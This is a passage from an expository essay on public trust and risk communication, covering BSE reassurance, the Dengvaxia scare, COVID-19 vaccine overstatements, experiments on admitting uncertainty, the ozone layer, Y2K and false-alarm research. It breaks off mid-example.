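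Other participants read the same arguments, presented as the views of invented public health experts. The researchers had designed each expert's photograph and list of publications to suggest certain values, and had checked with other volunteers that they did. The division widened when the expert who seemed to share a participant's values took the side the participant already favoured and an expert with opposite values took the other side. When the experts swapped sides, the division disappeared.

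Participants of every outlook gave weight to expert opinion. They disagreed with each other when they saw experts split along familiar political lines, which supports Kahan's theory that factual beliefs can become signs of group loyalty. But the experiment measured opinions after a few minutes of reading, not decisions about real children. Parents also rarely meet experts who argue against their own political side.

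### The limits of comparing two vaccines

The experiments show that signs of political conflict can divide people, but they don't show that Merck's campaign caused the real division. For that claim, Kahan relies mainly on the comparison with hepatitis B, and the two vaccines differed in many ways besides how they were introduced. Hepatitis B spreads through blood and from mother to baby as well as through sex, and by the 1990s doctors were vaccinating newborns as well as teenagers, so parents could easily accept the vaccine without thinking about sex. Gardasil arrived a decade later, after the MMR scare and in a more divided country. Merck's decisions also came close together, so we cannot tell from the comparison whether the girls-only approval did more damage than the lobbying.

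Uptake figures exaggerate the contrast between the hepatitis B and HPV vaccines. Kahan compares 90% coverage for hepatitis B with HPV completion rates of 33% for girls and 7% for boys. But most states required the hepatitis B vaccine for school, so families had a reason to get it whatever they believed. The CDC also did not recommend the HPV vaccine for all boys until 2011, shortly before researchers collected those figures. The early controversy slowed the HPV vaccine's adoption, but by 2023 about 61% of American teenagers were fully vaccinated. Most of them needed only two doses by then, instead of three.

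Evidence from other countries partly supports Kahan. Britain began offering the HPV vaccine in schools in 2008, to girls only, and more than 80% took it in most years, so a girls-only vaccine did not have to cause a political fight. But as well as keeping the vaccine voluntary, Britain sent nurses into schools, which made it much easier to get than in the United States.

Confidence in the HPV vaccine collapsed in Japan and Ireland without an American-style partisan dispute. In 2013 Japanese news reports described girls with chronic pain and seizures after vaccination, and the government stopped recommending the vaccine that June. Uptake fell from around 70% to less than 1%. Later research found no link between the vaccine and the symptoms, but the government did not resume its recommendation until 2022. In Ireland, a parents' group blamed the vaccine for chronic illness, and uptake fell from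 87% to about 50% in two years. Health officials responded with a campaign in which Laura Brennan, a young woman dying of cervical cancer, urged parents to vaccinate their daughters. By 2019 uptake was back to about 70%.

Hepatitis B vaccination has since become controversial in the United States too. In December 2025 the CDC's new advisory committee voted to stop recommending a dose at birth for every baby, and to leave the decision to parents and doctors when the mother tests negative for the virus. Quillette's *America's Public Health Is Under Attack* (2025), an opinion article, calls the dispute a preview of what happens when people who reject scientific methods control scientific institutions. The dispute supports Kahan's claim that a vaccine's political setting can matter more than the disease it prevents. But it arose inside the administrative system he credits with keeping the vaccine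 out of politics, so that system offers less protection when campaigners run it.

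## Official reassurance that went too far: British beef, Dengvaxia and COVID-19 vaccines

Most parents who refused the MMR vaccine were too afraid of a safe product. In the early 1990s, British ministers led the public to worry too little about beef. They said it was safe without mentioning the conditions its safety depended on, and people felt betrayed when scientists linked it to a fatal brain disease.

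### British beef

Vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in British cattle in 1986. The disease destroys the brain and is always fatal. It spread through feed that contained the remains of other cattle, and the government banned such feed in 1988. In November 1989 it also banned the sale of cattle brains, spinal cords and other high-risk offal for human food.

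Officials hoped that BSE would behave like scrapie, a similar disease that sheep have had for centuries without any known harm to people. They knew this was a guess. According to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a senior official in the agriculture ministry told colleagues in early 1988 that "we do not know" whether BSE could pass to humans. He said there was no evidence that it could, but nobody could say there was no risk.

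The public heard a simpler message, that beef was safe. In May 1990 a pet cat died of a disease like BSE, which weakened the comparison with scrapie because cats were not known to catch scrapie. That month the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered a beefburger to his four-year-old daughter in front of the cameras, and the chief medical officer announced that everyone could eat beef safely. Ministers were still saying this in 1994, when one told Parliament that anyone could safely eat beef, including children and hospital patients.

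Beef was safe only if slaughterhouses removed the dangerous offal. Sir Kenneth Calman, who became chief medical officer in 1991, later defended calling it safe. FWi's *Safe beef 'did not mean zero risk'* (1998) reports him saying that he had meant a negligible risk, just as people call a driver safe without expecting the driver never to crash. But people know that careful drivers sometimes crash, while few shoppers knew that scientists were unsure about beef, so they had no reason to think that "safe" beef might still carry a risk.

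### The announcement of March 1996

On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that doctors had found a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a rare, fatal brain disease, in ten people under 42. The government's advisory committee thought the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the 1989 offal ban. Dorrell added that there was still no scientific proof that beef could transmit the disease, and that the risk from eating beef was now probably extremely small.

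The debate in Hansard (1996) shows how little the earlier caveats had got through. Glenda Jackson, an opposition MP, asked whether the previous advice had not been "categorical" that BSE could not enter the human food chain. Dorrell replied that the advice had only ever been that there was no evidence of a link, and that the government had introduced its controls in case there was one. He was right about the advice, but ministers had spent six years restating "no evidence of a link" as "safe", and many people had understood them to mean that a link was impossible.

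Dorrell was more candid than his predecessors. He gave the committee's best guess before anyone had proved it, promised to publish the evidence and admitted that he did not yet have specific advice about children. But after years of confident statements, his qualified one still sounded evasive to Harriet Harman, who spoke for the opposition. She accused him of offering "yet more false reassurance" because he had quoted Calman's promise to go on eating beef.

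The European Union banned exports of British beef within days and did not fully lift the ban until 2006. The human disease turned out to be rarer than many people feared. NCJDRSU's *Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease in the UK (By Calendar Year)* (2025), from the unit that monitors CJD in Britain, counts 178 deaths from the new variant. Annual deaths peaked at 28 in 2000, and the last death was in 2016.

### What the Phillips inquiry found

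A public inquiry under Lord Phillips, a senior judge, spent more than two years investigating why officials had been so reassuring. The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) concludes that the government did not lie. Officials believed the risk to people was remote, and they were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction. The inquiry also rejected the popular suspicion that the agriculture ministry had put farmers before consumers. This precedent is more worrying than a cover-up, because honest officials who fear a panic could easily do the same again.

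The BSE Inquiry called the campaign of reassurance a mistake and said that BSE had also damaged public confidence in official statements about risk. The knowledge that cast doubt on the scrapie theory was never secret, but the government did not tell people that its view of the danger had changed. Some statements also did not mention that beef was safe only if the precautions worked. According to the inquiry, this gave people the impression that BSE could not infect humans, which was a significant reason they felt betrayed in 1996.

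Reassurance also weakened the precautions. The government did not tell the people who carried out and enforced the offal ban about the possible danger, and the inquiry found that many of them were less rigorous because they did not believe BSE threatened human life. When government vets made unannounced visits to slaughterhouses in 1995, they found failures at nearly half. Nobody knows whether these failures caused any deaths, but officials were telling the public to rely on rules that many slaughterhouses were not following properly.

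Calman's "negligible" turned out to be a fair description of the risk to any one person, since the 178 deaths amount to about one for every 330,000 people in Britain. But nobody could have known this in 1990. The disease takes years to appear and most people had eaten beef, so a serious epidemic was possible, and some scientists still thought so in the late 1990s. A calibrated official would have said then that beef was probably safe, that the offal ban was a precaution, and that it might take ten years to be sure.

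### Dengvaxia in the Philippines

Officials had not made clear how confident scientists were about the safety of British beef, and they did not make clear which children would benefit from Dengvaxia, the first licensed vaccine against dengue. Dengue is a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, and sometimes kills. In April 2016 the Philippine government began vaccinating schoolchildren aged nine and over in some of the worst-affected regions, aiming to reach about a million.

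On 29 November 2017 the manufacturer, Sanofi Pasteur, announced that the vaccine could increase the risk of severe dengue in people who had never had the disease. The government suspended the programme within days. By then more than 830,000 children had received at least one dose, and an estimated 80% to 85% of them had already had dengue, according to *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees*.

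The added risk probably arises because there are four types of dengue virus. A first infection gives lasting immunity only to the type that caused it. If a different type later infects the same person, the existing antibodies can attach to the virus without disabling it and help it enter cells, so second infections tend to be more dangerous than first ones. In a child who has never had dengue, Dengvaxia seems to act like a silent first infection, so the child's first real infection behaves like a second one. A child who has already had dengue faces that danger anyway, and the vaccine reduces it.

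Saranya Sridhar and colleagues at Sanofi and elsewhere published the figures in 2018, from trials that followed children for five years. Among those aged 9 to 16 who had already had dengue, 0.38% of vaccinated children and 1.88% of unvaccinated children went to hospital with it. Among those who had never had it, the figures were 1.57% and 1.09%. This increase could have been due to chance, but it was clearer when the analysis included younger children.

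Applied to 830,000 children, these rates imply about 10,000 fewer hospital admissions among those who had already had dengue, and 600 to 800 more among those who had not. The true numbers were probably smaller, because fewer than half the children received all three doses. The programme probably prevented far more serious illness than it caused. But it gave healthy children a vaccine that made some of them worse off, without first testing them to see which ones it might harm.

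Officials and the company had some warning. Trial results published in 2015 showed extra hospital admissions among the youngest vaccinated children, so regulators licensed Dengvaxia only for people aged nine and over. The virologist Scott Halstead argued in 2016 that the vaccine endangered children who had never had dengue, whatever their age. The WHO mentioned this possibility the same year but still recommended the vaccine for places where most children had already had dengue. Since 2018 it has advised testing people for past infection before vaccinating them.

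### The fall in vaccine confidence

*Vaccine confidence plummets in the Philippines following dengue vaccine scare* (Larson, Hartigan-Go and de Figueiredo, 2018) compares survey results from 2015, before the programme began, with answers to the same questions from 1,500 people in 2018. The share who strongly agreed that vaccines were safe fell from 82% to 21%.

These falls are among the largest in any vaccine survey, but they include only changes in the share of people who "strongly" agreed. Someone who moved from "strongly agree" to "tend to agree" adds to the fall even if they would still vaccinate their children. *The Philippines*, from the Vaccine Confidence Project, which Larson directs, gives the shares of people who agreed at all in 2015 and 2022.

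| Belief about vaccines | Strongly agreed, 2015 | Strongly agreed, 2018 | Agreed at all, 2015 | Agreed at all, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 82% | 21% | 98% | 83% |
| Effective | 82% | 22% | 98% | 87% |
| Important (2015 and 2022: for children) | 93% | 32% | 99% | 71% |

By 2022 most Filipinos said that vaccines were safe, but confidence had not returned to its 2015 level, and more than a quarter no longer agreed that children should have vaccines. The title of *Misinformation, infighting, backlash, and an ‘endless’ recovery* comes from policymakers interviewed for the study.

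Filipinos lost confidence in vaccines generally, though the announcement concerned only Dengvaxia. Ong Lim (2021) reports that in January 2018 some parents in Zamboanga City refused deworming tablets for their children because of the scare. Measles cases rose about eightfold between late 2017 and 2018, and in September 2019 the government declared a polio outbreak, 19 years after the country eliminated the disease. *Philippine disease outbreaks linked to vaccine fear* attributes the polio outbreak partly to parents' worries about vaccine safety.

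The Dengvaxia scare explains only part of this, because it worsened an existing weakness. According to the WHO, coverage with the first dose of measles vaccine had already fallen from above 80% in 2008 to below 70% in 2017, so many children were unprotected before Sanofi's announcement.

### Politics and prosecutions

Other countries reacted to the same news much more calmly. Dengvaxia was approved in 19 countries (Fatima and Syed, 2018, *Dengvaxia controversy*), and regulators elsewhere generally responded by changing the label or the guidance. The Brazilian state of Paraná had also vaccinated about 300,000 people in a public programme, without a comparable collapse in confidence. The news was less alarming there because the programme included many adults, who were more likely to have already had dengue. Even so, the comparison suggests that disclosure alone need not destroy trust.

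The Philippine programme was unusually exposed to politics. President Benigno Aquino's government bought the vaccine in 2015 and launched the programme about a month before the May 2016 election. When Sanofi made its announcement, Aquino's rival Rodrigo Duterte was president, and officials could blame the previous administration. In the LSHTM's *Dramatic drop in public confidence after Philippines dengue vaccine controversy*, Larson called the announcement a spark in an existing "political ferment".

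In January 2018 the Public Attorney's Office, which gives free legal help to the poor, began autopsies on vaccinated children who had died. It blamed the vaccine for the deaths, a much stronger claim than Sanofi had made. Ong Lim reports that in February an expert panel at the Philippine General Hospital found no direct link between the vaccine and the deaths it had reviewed. The office still went ahead with legal action against Janette Garin, the health secretary who had launched the programme, and other officials.

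Sanofi's statement described an added risk to a minority of children, and doctors cannot tell whether the vaccine made any single case of dengue worse. Based on the trial figures, the vaccine would have caused about one in seven dengue admissions among vaccinated children. Yet the press and public widely blamed the vaccine for illness and deaths among vaccinated children. The belief that Dengvaxia was killing large numbers of children therefore came more from the Public Attorney's Office and the news coverage than from Sanofi's statement.

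It is impossible to tell from the surveys how much the politicians and lawyers added to the damage from Sanofi's statement, because the 2018 interviews came after both. Dengvaxia also doesn't explain every fall in the region. *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake* found that confidence also plummeted in Indonesia between 2015 and 2018, where Muslim clerics had objected to pork-derived ingredients in a measles vaccine. And the politicians and lawyers had a real failing to point to. If the health department had said in 2016 that the vaccine might harm children who had never had dengue, Sanofi's statement would have confirmed a known concern and been harder to present as the exposure of a secret.

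The legal dispute has continued for almost nine years. In October 2026 an anti-corruption court acquitted Garin and several other health officials of graft and misuse of funds over the 3.55 billion peso purchase (Laqui, 2026, *Sandiganbayan acquits Garin in Dengvaxia vaccine case*). On 2 December Garin and other doctors filed perjury complaints against Tony Leachon, a doctor, over his sworn testimony about the programme (Antonio, 2026, *Doctors file raps vs Leachon over Dengvaxia*). The acquittal concerned how officials bought the vaccine, so it does not settle whether they were candid enough about its risks.

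A speaker at a 2025 dengue conference said that lingering fear from the Dengvaxia scare had also reduced the uptake of COVID-19 vaccines in the Philippines and several neighbouring countries, according to *Proceedings of the second annual dengue endgame summit*.

### What officials said about COVID-19 vaccines

The first COVID-19 vaccines were very effective, which made it tempting to promise too much. The main trials were designed to measure whether vaccinated people became ill, not whether they could still catch the virus without symptoms or pass it on. When the FDA authorised the Pfizer vaccine in December 2020, it said there was not yet evidence that the vaccine prevented transmission.

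In March 2021 a CDC study of about 4,000 health workers and other frontline staff found that full vaccination reduced infections by 90%. The agency's director, Rochelle Walensky, said on television that day that vaccinated people "do not carry the virus, don't get sick". The study had not shown complete protection, and the CDC qualified her remark within days. In July 2021 President Joe Biden told an audience, "You're not going to get COVID if you have these vaccinations."

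By then Biden's claim was plainly wrong. The Delta variant was spreading, and within ten days the CDC published a study of a Massachusetts outbreak in which about three-quarters of 469 cases were in fully vaccinated people. The study showed that vaccinated people could catch the virus in large numbers, but not that the vaccines had stopped working, because most people there had been vaccinated. After Omicron appeared in late 2021, British data showed that two doses gave little protection against symptomatic infection after about six months. Protection against severe illness and death lasted much better.

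| Claim in 2021 | Evidence at the time | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated people do not catch the virus | About 90% fewer infections, over a few months | Much weaker with Delta and Omicron, and faded within months |
| Vaccinated people do not pass it on | Indirect, from fewer infections | Some reduction, smaller with Delta and short-lived |
| Vaccines prevent severe illness and death | Strong | Still strong, though boosters helped |

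Some critics later made the opposite error and said that the vaccines had never reduced transmission. English household data from early 2021 showed that vaccinated people who caught the virus were 40% to 50% less likely to infect those they lived with. Officials had therefore exaggerated a real benefit, which mattered because many governments restricted where unvaccinated people could go or work, partly on the grounds that this protected others.

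### Whether trust recovered

Americans trust scientists less than they did at the start of the pandemic. Pew Research Center found that 87% had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in April 2020, compared with 73% in October 2023 and 76% a year later. KFF, a health policy organisation, found that trust in the CDC as a source of information about vaccines also fell, from 63% in September 2023 to 50% in September 2025. But much of that fall came in 2025, after Kennedy took charge of the health department, so it may reflect his changes more than what Walensky said in 2021.

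Pew also found a sharp difference between parties. Between April 2020 and October 2024, confidence in scientists fell from 85% to 66% among Republicans, but only from 91% to 88% among Democrats. Both groups heard the same overstatements, so if those alone had caused the decline, Democrats should have lost more trust. School closures, vaccine mandates and political loyalty all probably contributed, and overclaiming may have done the most damage among people who already had another reason to be suspicious.

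*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* provides more direct evidence, from a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccination. Almost 35% said that what scientists and politicians had told them about COVID-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those 265 people, about 91% blamed communication they could not understand, and about 61% felt that key information was missing, such as the harms, the uncertainties or the size of the benefit. People are not always good judges of what changed their minds, and those who already disliked the vaccine had an incentive to blame the government. Even in this hesitant group, about two-thirds did not report becoming more sceptical for this reason.

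### Experiments on admitting uncertainty

Officials often avoid caveats because they expect caveats to put people off. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) tested that expectation in November 2020, before most people had heard how well the vaccines worked. In the study, 328 British adults imagined a government representative announcing a new vaccine. Half read that it was 60% effective and would allow the government to lift restrictions. The others read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and that restrictions might end. Everyone then read that, according to the most reliable research, the vaccine was nearer to 40% effective.

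At first, both groups were equally trusting and equally willing to have the vaccine, although the researchers had expected the confident announcement to do better. Both groups lost trust after reading the contradictory research, but those who had heard the confident version lost more. The difference was a modest 0.34 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group at that point, the one who had heard the cautious version would be more trusting about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording made no difference.

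Willingness to be vaccinated also fell more in the confident group, again by 0.34 standard deviations. But the gap between the groups at the end was smaller, at 0.20, and could have been due to chance. The two announcements differed in several ways, so the promise about restrictions may have mattered as much as the missing range. The vaccine was invented, and people reacted within a few minutes, with no time to forget the first announcement or hear it repeated.

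Batteux and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a different result, in which messages expressing uncertainty about a vaccine reduced both trust and willingness to be vaccinated from the start. They suspect the wording explains the difference. The message in that experiment included the words "we are not sure exactly how effective it will be", which gave people no estimate of effectiveness, whereas a range gives them a rough idea of what to expect.

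Larger studies support this. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four experiments and a trial on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in all. They added either a numerical range or a verbal caveat to news-style reports on subjects such as unemployment, immigration and climate change. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but numerical ranges reduced their trust only slightly. Verbal caveats reduced it more. Readers' existing views on a topic did not change how they responded, even when the topic was one they disagreed about.

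In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. Giving a range made the number seem slightly less trustworthy but had no effect on trust in its source. But averages may hide a minority who react badly. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews older studies of environmental risks in which 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as the opposite.

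### Experiments on admitting drawbacks

Admitting a drawback puts people off a technology more than admitting uncertainty about a number. In 2021 the political scientist Michael Bang Petersen and three colleagues published experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, who read different descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine. The descriptions openly disclosed negative features, openly disclosed positive ones, or gave vague reassurance. People who read about the negative features were less willing to accept the vaccine, but they trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

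A health department that is frank about a drawback of a safe and effective vaccine may therefore lose some uptake, and during an epidemic people can die as a result. But it avoids a larger loss later if the drawback would have come out anyway. Suppose frankness reduces uptake by 4 percentage points now, while concealment, if discovered, would reduce uptake of a later, equally important vaccine by 20 points. Frankness then gives higher uptake overall if the chance of discovery is above 20% (4 in 20). With Dengvaxia the chance was much higher, because Sanofi was still following the children in its trials.

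Batteux's results suggest that when officials are uncertain about a number, giving a range may win as much initial trust as making a confident claim. If so, even a small chance of contradiction makes the range a better choice. The range also has to reflect officials' real uncertainty. In the experiment, the later figure of 40% fell outside the stated range of 50% to 70%, and even people who had heard the range trusted the government less afterwards.

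## Warnings that were heeded, and what false alarms do to trust

British ministers lost the public's trust because a danger they had played down turned out to be real. People who warn of a danger can also lose trust when the harm doesn't happen, even if it was prevented because others took the warning seriously. Scientists who warned about the ozone layer largely avoided this problem because they could measure both the damage and the recovery. The programmers who repaired the year-2000 computer bug had no such measurements, and many people now think the bug was a myth.

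### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. The European Environment Agency dates the first clear signal for action on CFCs to 1974.

Molina and Rowland described a specific mechanism that other chemists could test step by step, so nobody had to take the warning on trust. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last long enough to drift up to the ozone layer, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. It then passes that atom to a free oxygen atom and can react with ozone again, so one chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone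 molecules.

American environmental groups were also asking for an easy change, because roll-on deodorants and pump sprays already existed. People bought far fewer CFC sprays even before the US government banned most of them in 1978. DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, objected that the theory was unproven, but promised to stop production if good evidence showed harm.

The warning about CFCs looked exaggerated in 1984, a year before the strongest evidence for it arrived. The US National Academy of Sciences had estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2% to 4%. In 1985 British scientists in Antarctica reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by roughly a third. The models had not predicted this "ozone hole" because they left out reactions on the surfaces of ice clouds.

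In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs. They later tightened it to a full phase-out, as measurements from aircraft tied the ozone hole to chlorine and companies developed substitutes. Every country eventually joined. A UN-backed assessment in 2022 projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. A NASA team estimated in 2009 that without controls two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065.

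The ozone campaign still left some confusion. In 2010 a Yale University survey found that large majorities of Americans wrongly thought the ozone hole and spray cans caused global warming. The hole is not a cause. CFCs do trap heat, and phasing them out has slowed warming, but the main cause is carbon dioxide, mostly from fossil fuels. The confusion probably didn't come from a false claim by ozone campaigners. Both problems involved invisible gases and were in the news in the late 1980s, so people could easily apply the explanation they already knew to the newer problem. The mistake matters because someone who blames spray cans for global warming may think governments have already dealt with it.

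### The year-2000 bug

Many older computer programs saved memory by storing only the last two digits of the year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, recalls fears in the 1990s that the power and water supply would fail and that banks would lose their records of savings and debts. Governments and companies spent several years checking and repairing their systems. The United States spent about $100 billion, and estimates of worldwide spending range from about $200 billion to $500 billion.

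Nothing serious happened on 1 January 2000. In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist Quiggin (2005) concludes that most of the money spent on the Y2K bug achieved nothing, relying mainly on the experience of countries that did little. Italy's national committee on the bug did not meet until February 1999, and its head estimated later that year that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. A British business group told travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. But these countries had no more trouble than the United States, and neither did the many schools and small businesses that had made no repairs.

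People who ran the repair programmes replied that the late starters had done more than it seemed. The UN-sponsored International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) reported that fixing a line of code cost $1 to $2 in 1996 but a few cents by the end, because programmers had developed good automatic tools. The early starters had also discovered that few power stations or telephone systems depended on dates, so others did not have to repeat their tests. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, added that some countries had set their computers' clocks back or switched to manual operation.

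Quiggin asks why, in that case, Australia did not copy Italy and wait. This is a fair criticism of Australia's spending in 1999, but not every country could have waited, because someone had to build the tools and run the tests. Even specialists overestimated part of the problem until late that year. In late 1998 and early 1999 they expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside machines, to fail. Tests in the last three months of 1999 lowered that forecast to 0.001%.

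Quiggin also argues that the evidence was clear by the middle of 1999. Many organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year, and the consultancy Gartner Group expected 35% of all failures to occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since no critical system had failed in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero, even without further repairs. That inference is too strong, because organisations had already repaired many of their most vulnerable systems. But a forecast of general collapse should have looked much weaker by then.

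Quiggin would have repaired the critical systems thoroughly and fixed the rest only when something went wrong, an approach called "fix on failure". It works well when people notice the failure. In Gulf Times, Thomas, a software engineer, describes a medical screening program that had worked perfectly for a decade. From January 2000 it produced wrong results, and some high-risk women were told they did not need further tests. The results were believable, so they did not get attention at once as a crash would have.

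Neither side was impartial. The senators and the UN-sponsored centre were judging their own campaigns, and Quiggin had publicly predicted in 1999 that little would happen. The evidence from abroad is also incomplete, although no country could have hidden a national blackout. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reports the committee chairman's claim that many people overseas were too embarrassed to admit their problems. His committee found that 32 countries had officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many.

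The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In *Y2K*, a retrospective written 25 years later, Quiggin accepts that the repairs were a success for large organisations whose critical systems needed correct dates, but objects to treating every device, down to the office microwave, as a possible threat. *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, also called the effort a success but noted some unnecessary hardware upgrades. The core repairs were probably worth making, and much of the rest was probably waste. Nobody can say how the cost divides between them, because neither the American nor the Australian government published a serious analysis of costs and benefits.

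Quiggin attributes the waste mainly to incentives. Managers who argued for fewer checks would get little credit for saving money and might face a lawsuit if anything broke, while those who overspent could always say that the repairs had worked. Quiggin suggests giving someone the formal job of arguing against the consensus, like the "devil's advocate" who once opposed candidates for sainthood in the Catholic Church.

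According to Quiggin, most people now remember the Y2K bug as another panic and false alarm. The description of Thomas's lecture mentions a widespread belief that greedy consultants invented it. Yet by late 1999 governments were correctly forecasting only minor disruption. People seem to have remembered the more dramatic predictions and held them against everyone who gave a warning.

### Counting false alarms

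If most well-known warnings had turned out to be false, people would have good reason to discount new ones. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, published by the European Environment Agency in 2013, is an attempt to count the false ones. The precautionary principle is the idea that governments may act against a serious danger before the evidence is conclusive. According to Cambridge Network, its critics see it as a blunt instrument for killing off new technologies.

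Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people in industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. Most came from a few books and articles by critics of regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had taken regulatory action and scientists were later at least 67% confident that the suspected danger did not exist.

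| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Loss of the ozone layer |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| No government took regulatory action | 11 | MMR and autism |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

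Four out of 88 is about 5%, but that figure doesn't measure how often warnings turn out to be false. The MMR scare, for example, is missing from the four only because no government withdrew the vaccine. The 32 unsettled cases include GM organisms, which the National Academies did not review until three years later. Another 32 cases have a clear verdict of real or false, and one in eight of those was false. Counting all 11 unregulated alarms as false would raise the share to about a third, but that is too high because at least one of them, the Dalkon Shield contraceptive, did injure women.

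The choice of cases also limits what the count can show. Hansen and Tickner started with alarms that critics had already attacked, so they left out warnings that everyone accepts were right and false ones that everyone has forgotten. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and cite a 2007 discussion of the problem by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. Their main finding is still useful because critics of regulation had an incentive to choose strong examples of false alarms, yet more than a quarter of their examples were real dangers.

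Hansen and Tickner also argue that false alarms may do less lasting damage than missed dangers, because governments can quickly notice and remove an unnecessary rule. But Kenya took almost ten years to lift the ban on GM imports that it imposed after Séralini's rat study.

In the swine flu case, a reasonable warning led to an excessive response. In January 1976 a new flu virus infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Gerald Ford's scientific advisers unanimously supported vaccinating the whole country. One member of an earlier advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the virus spread. The committee never properly discussed this, apparently because some members thought that distributing the vaccine at that point would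 take too long.

About 40 million Americans had the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. Officials stopped the programme in December, after reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal, of a rare nerve disease called Guillain-Barré syndrome. It affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision to vaccinate was clearly wrong, given what scientists knew. But two small studies had suggested by then that the virus was mild, and stockpiling the vaccine would have let officials wait for better evidence before exposing millions of people to the risk of a side effect.

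### Tornado warnings

The effects of false alarms are easier to study with tornadoes, because American forecasters issue so many warnings. About three in four are false alarms, meaning that no tornado occurs in the place and period they cover. Forecasters have long worried about a cry-wolf effect, in which people stop responding to warnings after earlier ones seemed false.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes in different parts of the United States between 1986 and 2004. They used a statistical model to separate the effect of false alarms from other influences on the number of casualties. Where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people than expected and injured 14% to 32% more. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much the rate typically varies between places.)

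This is the strongest evidence that false alarms can be deadly, because it is based on actual deaths. But Simmons and Sutter did not measure what people believed or did when they heard a warning, and places with many false alarms might also differ from other places in ways the model did not account for.

Later studies asked people directly, with mixed results. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and compared their answers with official records. People thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their impression of how often false alarms happened had no relation to the actual rate in their county. The actual rate did not predict whether they took shelter or other precautions. Yet people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to say they took precautions, perhaps because people who follow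 the weather closely both perceive more false alarms and take more precautions. The survey relied on people's own accounts of what they did, and they may have overstated their precautions.

Lim and colleagues also review an earlier survey of 804 people by Joseph Trainor and others. It too found that people did not know their county's false-alarm rate, but the rate did predict whether they took protective action. Another study led by Joseph Ripberger found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced trust in the National Weather Service. The cry-wolf effect may therefore be real, but it seems smaller and less consistent than the fable suggests. It may also be different for warnings about new technologies, which are much rarer and take years to test.

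Forecasters can reduce false alarms by warning less often, but then they miss more tornadoes. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that American forecasters have made this trade in recent years. Simmons and Sutter estimated that the harm from more false alarms was about equal to the benefit of earlier warnings, so forecasters could not save lives just by trading one for the other.

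Warnings may work better when they give the odds. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that, in Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn's research on winter weather, people were more likely to trust and follow a warning that included a probability. Lim and colleagues say the same research found no significant difference from lowering the rate of false alarms.

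### How much trust a false alarm should cost

When a warning includes a probability, people can also work out how much it should count against the person who gave it if no disaster follows. Suppose two people warn of disasters, and both give each disaster a 5% chance of happening. One is right, but the other exaggerates, and the true chance is only 0.5%. We hear one of them warn of ten unrelated disasters. We don't know which person it is, so we start by giving each a 50% chance of being the one we hear. None of the disasters happens.

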